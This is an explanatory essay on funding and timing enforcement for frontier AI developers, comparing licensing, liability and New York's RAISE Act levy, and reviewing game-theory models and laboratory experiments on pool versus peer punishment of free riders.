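# Governing frontier AI: pooled enforcement in advance versus sanctions after the fact

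## When enforcement is paid for and when it acts

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). A developer can test its models for longer, guard them better against theft or hold back a release. These steps can lower the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon or will itself attack computer networks unsupervised. The developer bears the expense and delay alone, but most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Some of it goes to rivals, who would share in the public anger and new restrictions after a disaster whichever company had caused it. This safety effort resembles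 what economists call a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it.

Economists study such situations with the public goods game. Several players each decide whether to put money into a common project, which multiplies the money and pays it out to the group. Everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does, but each player gains by free riding, which means contributing nothing and still sharing in what the others' money produces. AI safety only partly resembles this game. Customers want models that behave, so a developer keeps some of the return on its own safety work, and the free-riding problem comes from the benefits that go to others. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety spending that brings no market advantage. They cite a recorded interview and no spending figures,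 so the mechanism is plausible rather than measured.

The usual remedy is to punish free riders, but someone has to pay for it. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, point out that a system of sanctions is itself a public good, because every contributor benefits when free riders fear punishment, even contributors who don't pay for it. A player who contributes to the project but leaves others to pay for enforcement is a second-order free rider. Sanctions meant to make everyone pay for safety therefore raise the same free-rider problem over who pays for enforcement, and when.

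### Two meanings of "in advance"

Enforcement is ex ante when it acts before a violation or harm occurs, and ex post when it acts afterward. Proposals for AI mostly rely on two ex ante methods. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's permission before carrying on an activity, and the authority can withdraw that permission. In pre-deployment review, an outside body examines a particular model before its developer releases it, with or without the power to block the release. The main ex post method is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Strict liability imposes that duty even on careful companies, whereas under ordinary negligence law the victim must prove carelessness. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the field in much the same way but add that liability can also act in advance, because a company that expects a lawsuit may take more care.

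Sources draw the line between ex ante and ex post at different points, which causes much confusion. The AI Now Institute calls a measure ex post if it governs outcomes after the activity has begun. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) divides the timeline at a model's training and its release, and adds a middle stage, "ex-interim", after training but before deployment. Its example is a lender whose software decides who gets credit. A rule that takes effect before training can do little more than ban certain inputs. A penalty for bad loans may punish the lender for losses caused by a recession. Inspecting the finished software before the lender uses it avoids both problems. This is possible because software, unlike a loan officer's judgment, exists in full before it makes its first decision.

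Pre-deployment review of frontier models rests on the same logic, with two complications. First, Gillis and colleagues concede that inspection may cost the regulator more than counting bad outcomes. Second, a frontier developer often uses a model internally before releasing it, so a review timed to the release could come after the danger has begun. California's statute addresses internal use by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three months.

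Gillis and colleagues also distinguish the stage a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. For example, a regulator can require a developer to test its model before release but look at the test records only if something goes wrong.

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone intervenes, and who intervenes. A later chapter, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), keeps the same dimensions. Neither classifies methods by when society commits the resources, but the game theory does. Under pool punishment, players pay into a fund for sanctions before the joint project starts, and the sanctions fall on free riders afterward. Sigmund and colleagues liken this to paying toward a police force. Because pool punishment is funded in advance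 but acts after the fact, a finding in its favor does not by itself support licensing, which acts in advance.

Taking the two questions separately gives four combinations.

| When resources are committed | When the authority acts | Example | Cost if nothing ever goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before the violation or harm | A licensing agency | Examiners' salaries, and delay for every applicant |
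| Before | After the violation or harm | A police force; pool punishment | Officers' salaries; contributions to the fund |
| When the need appears | Before the violation or harm | An improvised emergency order blocking a release | Almost none |
| Afterward | After the violation or harm | A victim's lawsuit | Almost none |

Early and late funding differ in degree. A victim who sues relies on courts that taxpayers already fund, and the official who signs an emergency order already draws a salary. But neither has anything in place specifically for AI cases, such as staff who know the models or a standing right to inspect them. Early funding also doesn't have to be tied to one type of violation. A police officer on patrol can catch many types of violator, which Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, calls general enforcement. The public pays for the officer without knowing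 which types will turn up. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, with one staff watching for stolen models, false safety claims and unreported accidents.

### Pools that police and pools that pay

An enforcement pool is a fund that several parties pay into in advance to detect and sanction violations. New York is setting one up for frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, large frontier developers must pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have paid their share and filed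 a disclosure statement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such levy.

New York has begun paying for enforcement before there is any violation to punish. *NYS' new AI office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the new office's first full-time appointment in September. In November the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have to file and pay but need no permission to release a model, so the scheme is registration, not licensing. Enforcement acts mostly after a violation, and the main sanctions are penalties that the Attorney General seeks in court.

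The statute also penalizes companies that leave their competitors to pay for the office. Such a company can owe an amount equal to its unpaid assessments, plus $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The daily charge adds up to $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The ban on operating is a stronger threat, if the state is willing to use it.

An industry may also pay into a compensation pool, a fund or insurance arrangement that several parties share and that pays for harm rather than enforcement. It lets victims get their money even when the company responsible has none. But it can weaken deterrence through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer 30 and prevent expected harm of 100. A developer that must pay for all the harm itself takes the precaution. If five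 developers split the cost of any harm equally, the same developer would spend 30 to save only 20, so it skips the precaution. The other four members would have received the remaining 80 of the benefit. Sharing the cost therefore turns each developer's private decision about care into a public goods problem, in which members have an incentive to free ride. Contributions to an enforcement pool have the opposite effect, at least if the inspectors are competent, because more funding makes them more likely to catch a careless member.

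### Three hard cases

A fine for failing to file a safety plan is ex post relative to the violation but ex ante relative to harm, because it can be imposed before any harm occurs. Shavell's 2003 chapter puts such fines in their own stage, between preventing an act and penalizing harm. Its example is a hotel that operates without sprinklers and pays a fine whether or not a fire breaks out.

Fining the act has the practical advantage that it can deter people who could not pay for the harm, as Shavell shows with a numerical example. An act brings a person a benefit of 50 and carries a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the law penalizes only the harm, it deters nobody with assets below 500, because their expected loss is less than the benefit of 50. If the law instead imposes a fine of 100 on every such act,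 assets of 50 are enough for deterrence, because the person would lose as much as they gained.

The example assumes that detection is certain. If inspectors caught only one violation in ten, the person would again need assets of 500 before the fine outweighed the benefit, and fining the act would lose its advantage. By this reasoning, fining acts is better than fining harm only where the authority is more likely to detect the act than the act is to cause harm. An enforcement pool pays for that detection. A missing safety plan is easy to spot, much like missing sprinklers, but it is harder to spot a developer ignoring a plan it has published.

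California and New York penalize both failing to write a plan and failing to follow it, at up to $1 million for a first violation. Shavell observes that a fine for skipping a precaution has to exceed the cost of the precaution. A million dollars probably exceeds the cost of writing a plan, but it may be far less than the cost of following one. A plan might require a company to hold back a release for weeks, and $1 million is less than a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

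An industry levy that falls due only after an accident, such as the one American law imposes on owners of nuclear reactors, is harder to classify because the duty to pay exists beforehand but the money moves afterward. How far it counts as committing resources in advance depends on how reliably the companies would pay. For AI there is some reason to doubt that they would, since an accident serious enough to trigger the levy might frighten investors and customers away from the whole industry just as payment came due. The levy also funds no inspectors before an accident. If the proceeds go to victims, it is a compensation pool, and equal shares would weaken each member's incentive in the way described above. Members do have a reason to watch one another, since they all pay for one company's carelessness, but watching also costs money, and each would prefer that another did it.

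The levy may also lack an advantage that Sigmund and colleagues see in pool punishment. Because players pay for punishment beforehand, anyone unwilling to pay stands out even when everyone contributes to the common project. A signed pledge to pay later would show that a developer is willing to pay, but not that it will be able to. If the legislature creates the levy only after the accident, developers will have signed nothing, and the levy will have deterred them only to the extent that they expected it.

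Under compulsory liability insurance, the developer pays premiums before any harm and the insurer pays victims after it. This alone is a compensation pool, and it invites carelessness unless the insurer charges a risk-based premium, one that rises and falls with the policyholder's own expected losses. But the insurer has money at stake from the day it signs, and it may inspect the developer, insist on precautions or refuse cover. If it does, the premiums pay for policing as well as compensation. Where the law forbids operating without cover, a private insurer's refusal has the same effect as an authority's denial of a license. A legal duty to buy insurance does not guarantee that insurers will inspect anyone or be able to price a risk with no history of claims, but it can secure money for victims up to the policy limit. Shavell gives insurance cover as one reason lawsuits deter ordinary accidents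 reasonably well, since it means the person at fault can often pay.

### The price of readiness

Enforcement set up in advance costs money even in years when nothing happens. Sigmund and colleagues note that players bear the costs of pool punishment even when there is no free rider to punish, which makes it look like the more expensive method. Shavell similarly argues that because most dangerous behavior hurts nobody, a legal system that acts only after harm has few cases. He estimates that pursuing all conduct that might cause ordinary accidents would plausibly multiply the caseload by at least a thousand. That figure is a guess about bad driving and icy sidewalks, and Shavell calls the discussion conjectural. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the number of cases matters much less for AI than the difficulty of each one.

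That difficulty is partly a matter of judgment, because an authority that approves products in advance must decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree. LawAI, a legal research institute, raises this objection to approval systems. A court that acts afterward does not need the experts to agree and can assign responsibility for harm that has already happened. But Curl and Rozenshtein observe that some harms are irreversible and that others, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, may happen too fast for any later remedy to matter. A defendant may also be unable to pay for the harm it caused. Under what conditions is it worth paying for enforcement that may never be needed?

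## Pool punishment and peer punishment in evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory studies how behavior spreads when people copy whoever is doing well. In the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, an enforcement pool becomes permanently established only if it also punishes people who refuse to contribute to it. Cooperation then stops breaking down, but everyone earns less than they would if individuals did the punishing themselves. Results differ in later models where players cannot refuse to take part, the enforcer takes bribes, or everyone can see whether a pool exists.

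### The five strategies

The model has a population of M players. Repeatedly, N randomly chosen players get the option to take part in a joint project. Each participant may contribute a fixed amount c. Each contribution is multiplied by a factor r > 1 and divided equally among the other participants, so contributors get nothing back from their own contribution. Participants each earn (r − 1)c if they all contribute and zero if none do. Players who stay out earn a fixed payoff σ. If only one player wants to join, the project doesn't happen and that player also earns σ.

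Players can punish defectors, who join the project without contributing, in two ways. A pool punisher pays a fee G into a fund before the project starts and then contributes c. Each pool punisher in the group adds B to the fine on every defector, so with three pool punishers each defector is fined 3B. A peer punisher contributes c, waits to see who did not, and then fines each defector β at a personal cost γ.

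The paper's example simulations use groups of 5 drawn from a population of 100, with r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1. All four punishment amounts (G, B, β and γ) are 0.7.

| Strategy | Contributes to the project | Pays for punishment | Payoff if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Yes | Nothing | 2 |
| Defector | No | Nothing | 0 |
| Non-participant | Stays out | Nothing | 1 |
| Pool punisher | Yes | 0.7, before the project | 1.3 |
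| Peer punisher | Yes | 0.7 per defector, afterward | 2 |

The contributor in the first row is the second-order free rider of the previous section.

Pool punishment can get started only if 0 < σ < (r − 1)c − G. The left inequality means that staying out is better than joining a group of defectors, and the right one means that a project in which everyone pays both the contribution and the fee is better than staying out. With the numbers above, σ = 1 and the upper limit is (3 − 1) × 1 − 0.7 = 1.3, so the condition holds. It would fail if the fee rose above 1, because players would then do better by staying out. Peer punishment needs only σ < (r − 1)c, or 1 < 2 here, because peer punishers pay nothing to punish when everyone contributes.

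The fines must also be large enough to deter defection. A defector surrounded by pool punishers saves both c and G but pays N − 1 fines of B. A companion paper, *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010), gives the resulting condition for a very large population as c + G < (N − 1)B. Here c + G is 1.7 and (N − 1)B is 2.8, so the condition holds. A lone defector earns 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, while the pool punishers around it earn about 1.3.

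### How one strategy replaces another

Players learn by imitation. Occasionally, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random and may switch to that player's strategy. A parameter called imitation strength sets how much the payoff difference affects this choice. When it is weak, the player switches with a probability close to one half, whatever the payoffs. When it is strong, players always copy someone who earns more, never copy someone who earns less, and switch with probability one half if the two earn the same. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, which is called exploration.

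If exploration is rare, each newly tried strategy either dies out or spreads to the whole population before the next one appears. The population is then nearly always uniform, and it jumps from one uniform state to another. The odds of each jump depend only on the present state, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Knowing which new strategies can replace which existing ones is enough to find how much time the population spends in each state.

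The players in this process don't plan ahead or care about fairness. The next section covers laboratory work, such as *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, that tests whether real people choose in a similar way.

### Why an ordinary pool fails

Suppose first that peer punishment does not exist and that the pool fines only defectors. With strong imitation, the following takeovers are possible:

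- Defectors replace contributors. A lone defector saves the contribution and pays no fine, because nobody has funded a pool.
- Non-participants replace defectors, since they earn 1 and the defectors earn 0. A lone pool punisher could not do the same, because it would spend 1.7 and get nothing back.
- Contributors or pool punishers replace non-participants, but a newcomer of either type succeeds only half the time. Alone, the newcomer has no partner and earns σ like everyone else, so the next change is a coin toss: either the newcomer gives up or a second player copies it. Once there are two, they can run projects together and earn more than σ, and the rest of the population follows.
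- Contributors replace pool punishers, because they save the fee of 0.7 and pay no fine for it.

Each trial is equally likely to involve any of the three absent strategies, so the chance of a takeover is 1/3 where the newcomer always wins and 1/6 where it wins half the time. The long-run shares of contributors, defectors, non-participants and pool punishers are x, y, z and v. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For defectors, this means x/3 = y/3, so x = y. For non-participants, y/3 = z/6 + z/6, so y = z. For pool punishers, z/6 = v/3, so v = z/2. The shares are in the ratio 2:2:2:1 and add up to one, so they are 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, as the supplement to *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* reports.

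Pool punishers have the smallest share because the population enters their state only every other time it leaves non-participation. That state also lasts no longer than the others. Each time it appears, contributors displace the pool punishers, defectors exploit the contributors, and the cycle starts again.

Second-order punishment changes one step of this cycle. Contributors who have not paid into the pool now receive the same fine as defectors. A lone contributor among pool punishers would earn 2 − 2.8 = −0.8, so contributors can no longer take over. No other strategy can either, so once the population consists entirely of pool punishers, it stays that way. The population still enters that state whenever a pool punisher succeeds among non-participants, which eventually happens, so the long-run share of pool punishers is 100 percent.

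### Why peer punishment drifts

Peer punishers face the same three rivals, but contributors threaten them in a different way. When nobody defects, there is nobody to punish, so a contributor and a peer punisher both earn 2. Each is then equally likely to imitate the other, and a lone newcomer eventually takes over with probability 1/M. The chance that any given trial displaces peer punishers is therefore 1/(3M). In a population of 100, they last 300 trials on average, while each of the other uniform states lasts about three.

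The same balancing method gives the long-run share of peer punishers, w. The first two equations again give x = y = z. The flows into and out of the peer-punisher state balance when z/6 + x/(3M) = w/(3M), so w = x(M + 2)/2. The four shares are then in the ratio 2:2:2:(M + 2), and peer punishers make up (M + 2)/(M + 8) of the total. For M = 100, that is 102/108, or about 94 percent.

Second-order punishment does not raise this figure. Peer punishers can fine a contributor for failing to punish only if the contributor has left a defector in the group unpunished. When no one defects, contributors look exactly like peer punishers. The number of contributors can therefore grow unnoticed until a defector appears and too few players are left to punish it.

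When players pay for punishment in advance, those who haven't paid stand out even if everyone contributes to the public good. Advance payment also stops a regress. If players must punish those who fail to punish, some can leave that task to others, and so on without end. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that theorists usually assume a central authority controls all sanctions once it exists, which rules out free riding beyond the second order. A single payment funds sanctions against both defectors and non-payers, so a player cannot fund only one of them.

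Sigmund and colleagues compare two subway systems in the companion paper to show how punishing free riders differs from preventing free riding. In Paris, automatic doors make it nearly impossible to ride without a ticket. In Vienna, anyone can board, but inspectors fine riders they catch without one. Pool punishment corresponds to Vienna's inspectors. Both cities spend heavily in advance.

### The contest between the two systems

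When all five strategies compete, which one prevails depends on second-order punishment. The table gives each strategy's long-run share in a population of 100, calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column gives the average payoff, weighted by these shares and ignoring short transition periods.

| Systems available | Second-order punishment | Pool punishers | Peer punishers | Everyone else | Average payoff |
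|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | 14% | – | 86% | 1.04 |
| Pool only | Yes | 100% | – | 0% | 1.30 |
| Peer only | Either | – | 94% | 6% | 1.94 |
| Both | No | 0.3% | 95% | 5% | 1.95 |
| Both | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.30 |

Without second-order punishment, a peer punisher can move into a population of pool punishers and save the fee. With second-order punishment, pool punishers fine peer punishers as free riders because they haven't paid into the fund. It would make no difference if peer punishers also fined pool punishers. Nobody defects when only these two types are present, so nobody can tell that a pool punisher would not have punished a defector personally.

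The last row shows where the population ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Pool punishers cannot displace an established peer regime, because a lone pool punisher pays the fee and gains nothing. They can spread only after drift breaks down the regime, which takes about 400 trials on average with five strategies and 100 players. The population then passes through defection to non-participation, and from there it is about equally likely to reach either system first. This cycle repeats until the population reaches pool punishment, where it stays.

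These exact shares hold in the limit of rare exploration, where players seldom try new strategies. In the paper's simulations with more frequent exploration, a rate of about 1 in 100 is enough to destroy cooperation under peer punishment, and non-participants take over. Pool punishment with second-order fines survives much higher rates.

### What stability costs

According to the paper, pool punishment trades efficiency for stability. A population of peer punishers earns 2 each and a population of pool punishers earns 1.3, so the pool uses up 35 percent of the gains from the project. Players in the pool are only 0.3 better off than if they had not taken part.

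On these numbers, pool punishment's stability does not make up for its lower average income. Peer punishment yields an average of 1.94 even with its breakdowns included, because they are rare and cooperation soon recovers. Pool punishment still prevails because no player can gain by being the only one to leave it, even though everyone would be richer under peer punishment. However, a breakdown in the model only reduces players' income until cooperation returns. If a single breakdown could do lasting damage, a system that never collapses would be worth more, and the model does not include that benefit.

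The cost of pool punishment also depends on a debatable assumption about fees. Each pool punisher pays the full 0.7 however many others pay, so a group of five spends 3.5 on enforcement. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) examine a related model in which a single payment of 0.7 funds effective punishment for the whole group. If all five split that sum, with non-payers liable to a fine, each pays 0.14 instead of 0.7 and earns 1.86. An enforcement pool is therefore expensive in these models mainly when its total cost rises with every member who joins, since a fixed cost spread over many members takes a much smaller part of their income.

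### When players cannot opt out

If everyone has to take part, defectors win in the long run under both peer and pool punishment. A population of defectors stays that way because a lone contributor or pool punisher loses money, and nobody has the option of earning more by not taking part. Sigmund and colleagues find that second-order punishment does not restore cooperation in their simulations.

The exit option matters far more for starting a pool than for keeping one. With second-order punishment, a population of only pool punishers also resists newcomers in the compulsory game. In a large population of only pool punishers and defectors, contributing and paying the fee becomes the better choice once a defector's expected fines exceed 1.7. With five players to a group and B = 0.7, that happens when pool punishers make up more than about 61 percent of the population. Imitation alone almost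 never raises their share from zero to that level. An outside body that set up the pool by decree could in principle start it above the threshold, but the model doesn't include one.

The option to leave also has to be harmless to those who remain. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, test this in a peer-punishment game where each non-participant can add to or subtract from the common project. With r = 3 and an outside payoff of 1, peer punishers make up 86 percent of the population in the long run if outsiders have no effect. If each outsider takes 1 away from the project, that share falls to 13 percent and most players stay out. Helpful outsiders can also undermine cooperation. When the outside payoff is only 0.5 and each outsider adds 1 to the project, defectors take over completely. They live off what the outsiders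 provide, so leaving no longer yields a higher payoff than defecting, and the population can no longer escape defection that way.

Schoenmakers and colleagues replace the exit option with a change in what players know. Players learn whether anyone in their group has funded a pool before they decide whether to contribute. Some players can therefore be opportunists, who never pay into the pool and contribute only if one exists. A single payer is enough to establish the pool, which then fines every non-contributor 1.5. Because the fine is larger than the contribution of 1, opportunists contribute.

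Opportunists and pool punishers settle into a stable mixture. A pool punisher always earns 1.3, because its payment ensures that the group cooperates. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the four other players pays and 0 if none does. If a fraction x of the population are opportunists, the chance that all four others are opportunists is x⁴. The two strategies earn the same when 2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3, so x⁴ = 0.35 and x is about 0.77. Although less than a quarter of the population pays for enforcement and nobody fines the second-order free riders, about 73 percent of groups contain a payer and cooperate fully.

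This pool can also emerge when everyone defects. An opportunist surrounded by defectors also defects, so opportunists can become common by drift without lowering their payoffs. A single pool punisher then gets a whole group of them to contribute and earns 1.3, while members of the other groups earn nothing.

The result weakens the claim that an enforcement pool needs second-order punishment, but it rests on two conditions. Enough players must know about the pool (roughly three-quarters in the paper's example), and one payment must be enough to make the threat of punishment credible. When deterrence takes several payers, the mixture exists only for some parameter values. Even for those values, if players cannot opt out, the population may instead settle into a mix of defectors and opportunists, depending on its initial composition.

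### When punishment hits the wrong people or the enforcer takes bribes

The original model lets players punish free riders but not contributors. Its paper notes this omission and also leaves open "who guards the guardians".

Antisocial punishment, the punishing of people who contribute, does serious harm when individuals carry it out. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews research on an optional game with peer punishment and reports that allowing antisocial punishment returns cooperation to its level without any punishment. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), most antisocial punishers in that game are non-participants. By fining contributors, they protect themselves from being replaced by them. But antisocial punishment costs money, so it also has second-order free riders. In a model with players placed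 on a grid, *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) finds that this free riding can undo the effect of antisocial punishment.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) extend the 2010 game by letting players also set up antisocial pools, which punish contributors. If players cannot see which pools exist, antisocial pools lower the overall level of cooperation by about 6 percentage points. This comparison tests only the weaker version of pool punishment, in which the pool against defectors does not fine second-order free riders. If players can see the pools, García and Traulsen allow all 65 possible strategies and find the same mixture of payers and opportunists as Schoenmakers and colleagues. Antisocial pools then fail to spread because the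 existing pool fines their funders for not contributing, which leaves them worse off than the players already there.

Bribery is more damaging to the pool. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013), in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, start from the same parameters and add a player who pays the authority 0.35 to escape punishment. This briber avoids the contribution of 1 and the fee of 0.7, so after paying the bribe it earns 1.35 more than a pool punisher. Pool punishment is no longer stable, because bribers can always invade.

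The outcome depends on the severity of the central fine. When it is mild, peer punishers end up with about 93 percent of the population. They fine bribers directly, and bribing the authority gives no protection against them. A simulation with the original fine of 0.7 gives a similar result, so the possibility of bribery is enough to reverse the main finding of the 2010 paper. When the fine is very severe, pool punishers use it to drive out peer punishers, who haven't paid into the fund, and nobody is left to punish the bribers. In the long run, pool punishers hold 35 percent, non-participants 20 percent, bribers 19 percent and defectors 11 percent. Harsher central punishment therefore reduces cooperation once some players can avoid it through bribery.

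Abdallah and colleagues also test a hybrid strategy, in which players pay into the pool and, with the authority's permission, punish defectors personally. When central fines are severe, hybrids make up 96 percent of the population. The authors compare them to citizens who pay taxes and also bring lawsuits or serve on juries. Centrally funded enforcement and private sanctions can therefore support each other, provided that the central authority does not punish people for imposing private sanctions. But the authors concede that once hybrids are present, second-order punishment does not increase overall cooperation, which leaves open why anyone would set up such a pool. They suggest that an institution might make fewer mistakes about whom to punish, a benefit their model doesn't include.

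### Solvency, population size and reach

The 2010 model also doesn't check whether the fees from pool punishers cover the cost of punishing free riders. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) adds this check in a population arranged on a grid, where players interact with and copy their neighbors. Participation is compulsory. Each punisher pays a fee of 1 into the pool, which imposes a full fine on defectors and a fraction of it on second-order free riders. In this model, fines are an expense for the pool rather than income, so the pool is solvent if the fees cover the total of all the fines.

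Punishers and second-order free riders both contribute to the project, so punishers do better exactly when the fine for not paying into the pool is greater than the fee. If that fine is half the full one and the fee is 1, the threshold is a full fine of 2. Second-order free riders wipe out the punishers when the full fine is 1.99, and the reverse happens at 2.01.

Perc finds that the pool is solvent only where second-order free riders have died out. Under favorable conditions, the fees still cover the fines when up to half of the population defects. Second-order free riders do more harm than defectors because they compete with the punishers for the same role and replace them entirely when the fine is too low. Even after the second-order free riders are gone, the pool can run a deficit if fines are small and the gains from cooperation are modest. The model does not let the authority keep the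 fines it collects, which would make it easier to stay solvent.

Punishers on the grid can start in local clusters, but they cannot do so in a very large population where anyone may meet anyone. The 2010 model avoids this problem by using a small population, in which two newcomers among 100 non-participants soon meet and prosper. Sasaki and colleagues study an infinitely large population and find that rare pool punishers cannot spread even if players may opt out. Contributors, defectors and non-participants keep rising and falling in turn, and a rare pool punisher earns about the average payoff minus the fee. Second-order punishment still keeps the pool stable once most players fund it.

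Their solution starts with rewards. Some players pay into a fund that grows and pays out to everyone who contributed to the project, with a bonus for those who also pay for punishment. Rewarders can spread from small numbers because they get back part of what they put in. The bonus then makes it profitable to become a pool punisher, and pool punishers eventually replace the rewarders. The reward fund disappears once the pool can sustain itself. Sasaki and colleagues compare the fund to a subsidy for green cars that expires after the market has changed. This route works whether or not players can opt out, but the resulting pool is unstable without second-order punishment.

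A pool may also be unable to reach everyone in the project. Greenhouse gases released in one country affect the climate everywhere, but that country's penalties mostly apply only within its borders. Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, represent this limit with the chance that two players in the same project are close enough to punish each other. As this chance falls, free riders can expect lower fines. Peer punishers also spend less, because they pay only when they punish somebody, while pool punishers still pay the full fee.

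Limited reach therefore hurts pool punishment more than peer punishment. With the original numbers, a defector among peer punishers saves 1 and faces fines of 2.8 at full reach, so peer punishment deters defection when reach is above about 36 percent. A defector among pool punishers saves 1.7, which raises the threshold to about 61 percent. Between these thresholds, peer punishment can sustain cooperation but pool punishment cannot, even with second-order fines. In Bodnar and Salathé's model, too, neither form is effective at short reach, peer punishment works at intermediate reach, and pool punishment works only at long reach. The changes are abrupt, so a small loss of reach near a threshold can make a stable pool collapse. A lower fee or a heavier fine lowers the pool's threshold.

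## Experiments in which people choose how to enforce cooperation

Toshio Yamagishi's *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986) reported the first experiment with a punishment fund. Players could pay into a fund that automatically fined whoever had contributed least to the group's project. Later experimenters added two features of the 2010 model: second-order punishment and a choice between a fund and peer punishment. People usually pay into a fund if it also fines those who don't pay into it, but rarely otherwise. Whether the fund leaves them better off depends largely on how they split its cost.

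### A direct test of the 2010 model

Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the model's predictions in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012). They put 100 volunteers into groups of five that stayed together throughout. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join the project and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the result equally among everyone who joined.

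Unlike in the model, contributors received a share of the return on their own money. When all five took part, a contributor got back €0.31 of the €0.50, so free riding saved only €0.19. When three or fewer took part, contributors got back at least what they put in.

Peer punishers paid €0.50 to fine each free rider €1. Pool punishers paid €0.50 into a fund, which the instructions called the "police", and each payment added €1 to every free rider's fine. Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the pool, and eight had both. After two practice games, each group played 25 rounds. Only free riders faced fines in the first ten rounds, and second-order punishment applied from round 11 onward.

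In the eight groups that had both systems, a majority of members paid into the pool in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, significantly more than half. No group had three or more members use peer punishment in any of those rounds.

This is weaker evidence of a preference than the paper's title suggests. Once one other member pays into the pool, refusing to pay costs €1 and paying costs €0.50, so even a player who dislikes the pool has a reason to pay into it. The experimenters imposed this rule and always introduced it after round 10, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of ten rounds of experience. Traulsen and his coauthors describe the pool punishers as "stably trapping each other".

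The pool was also expensive. If everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, each player earns 3.1 × €0.50 − €0.50 = €1.05 per round. If everyone also pays the fee, each earns €0.55, which is only €0.15 more than staying out.

| Earnings per player per round | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| €1.05 | Theoretical best: all contribute, nobody pays for punishment |
| €0.79 | Highest observed average, reported for peer punishment |
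| €0.55 | Theoretical: all contribute and all pay the pool fee |
| €0.51 | Observed average with only the pool, after second-order punishment began |
| €0.40 | Staying out |

The €0.51 must be the level to which earnings fell, although the paper's wording could also mean that they fell by that amount. The paper reports a loss of about a third, and a fall of €0.51 from at most €0.79 would be nearly two-thirds. Earnings also fell significantly in the groups that had both systems.

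Several of the model's predictions failed or were not confirmed. The model predicted that peer punishment would prevail when it was the only system, but a majority used it in 27 percent of the last ten rounds. Most players contributed anyway, so there was rarely anyone to punish. Where only the pool was available, a majority paid into it in 83 percent of those rounds. With six groups in each case, neither figure differs significantly from 50 percent. The model also predicted that peer punishment would lead when both systems were available without second-order punishment, but people rarely used either, though they used the pool slightly more.

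### Choosing which rules to live under

Players in the 2012 experiment could escape second-order punishment only by paying or by leaving the project. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, gave players more options. They divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, and each group played 50 rounds. In each round, students could join a project with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment pool, or they could stay out. The pool could fine only students who had joined its project. In nine groups the pool fined only free riders, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid into it.

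Each contributor gave up one unit, worth €0.10, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the other players. The pool fee was half a unit. If everyone cooperated, each player therefore earned 2 units under peer punishment and 1.5 under the pool, on top of a fixed allowance.

Both sets of groups began with similar choices but then diverged:

| | Pool fines free riders only | Pool also fines non-payers |
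|---|---|---|
| Chose the pool project, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the pool project, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Chose the peer project, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Contributions, as a share of all decisions | 48.9% | 88.2% |

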